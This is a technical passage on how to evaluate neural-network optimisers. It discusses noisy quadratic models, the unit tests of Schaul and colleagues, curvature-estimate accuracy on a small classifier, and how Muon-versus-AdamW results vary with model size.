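A quadratic with unequal curvatures and added noise is almost as simple as the four standard functions, but there is better evidence that its results carry over to neural networks. Guodong Zhang and colleagues (2019) used one in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?* to predict that momentum would help little with small batches, where noise limits progress, and more with large ones. They also predicted that correcting for curvature would keep larger batches useful. Their experiments on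 real networks matched both predictions. This supports using the model for questions about noise and batch size, but not for choosing between Muon and SOAP, because the model has no weight matrices.

Curvatures of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/10,000 are a convenient choice for such a test. The effective rank is 9.8, compared with 10,000 for the Quadratic. With K = 10, sampling roughly halves the best step size for a gradient in the steepest direction, compared with a thousandfold cut on the Quadratic. An improved gradient estimator would therefore help much less here. Running both functions would show how much its advantage depends on having thousands of equally curved directions.

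Unit tests for optimisers are designed to diagnose specific weaknesses. Schaul, Antonoglou and Silver (2013), in *Unit Tests for Stochastic Optimization*, proposed a large collection of small problems that each isolate one difficulty, such as a cliff, a saddle point or a particular kind of noise. The difficulties can also be combined. A failed test points to a weakness that an average over four functions would hide. Passing more tests than another optimiser is not evidence that an optimiser trains networks faster, because nobody knows how often each difficulty occurs in training.

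Small real networks have features that test functions leave out, and their exact gradient can still be computed. Qiu, Hong and colleagues compared curvature estimates at 1,875 points along each training run of a small digit classifier. In one layer, ZoVH's error was a ninth of the central-difference estimator's, close to the eightfold improvement they had found on the Quadratic and Rosenbrock functions. The accuracy gain carried over to a network, but it is weak evidence about training speed because the curvature estimate contributes so little to ZoVH's step.

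Even among real networks, the result of a comparison can depend on model size. Dbouk and colleagues found the same rough tie from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, so a small model would have been enough to answer that question. In Wen and colleagues' benchmark, Muon beat AdamW, but its advantage was larger in the smallest models than in the bigger ones. Repeating a comparison at several sizes, and retuning at each, shows whether an advantage is stable or shrinking.
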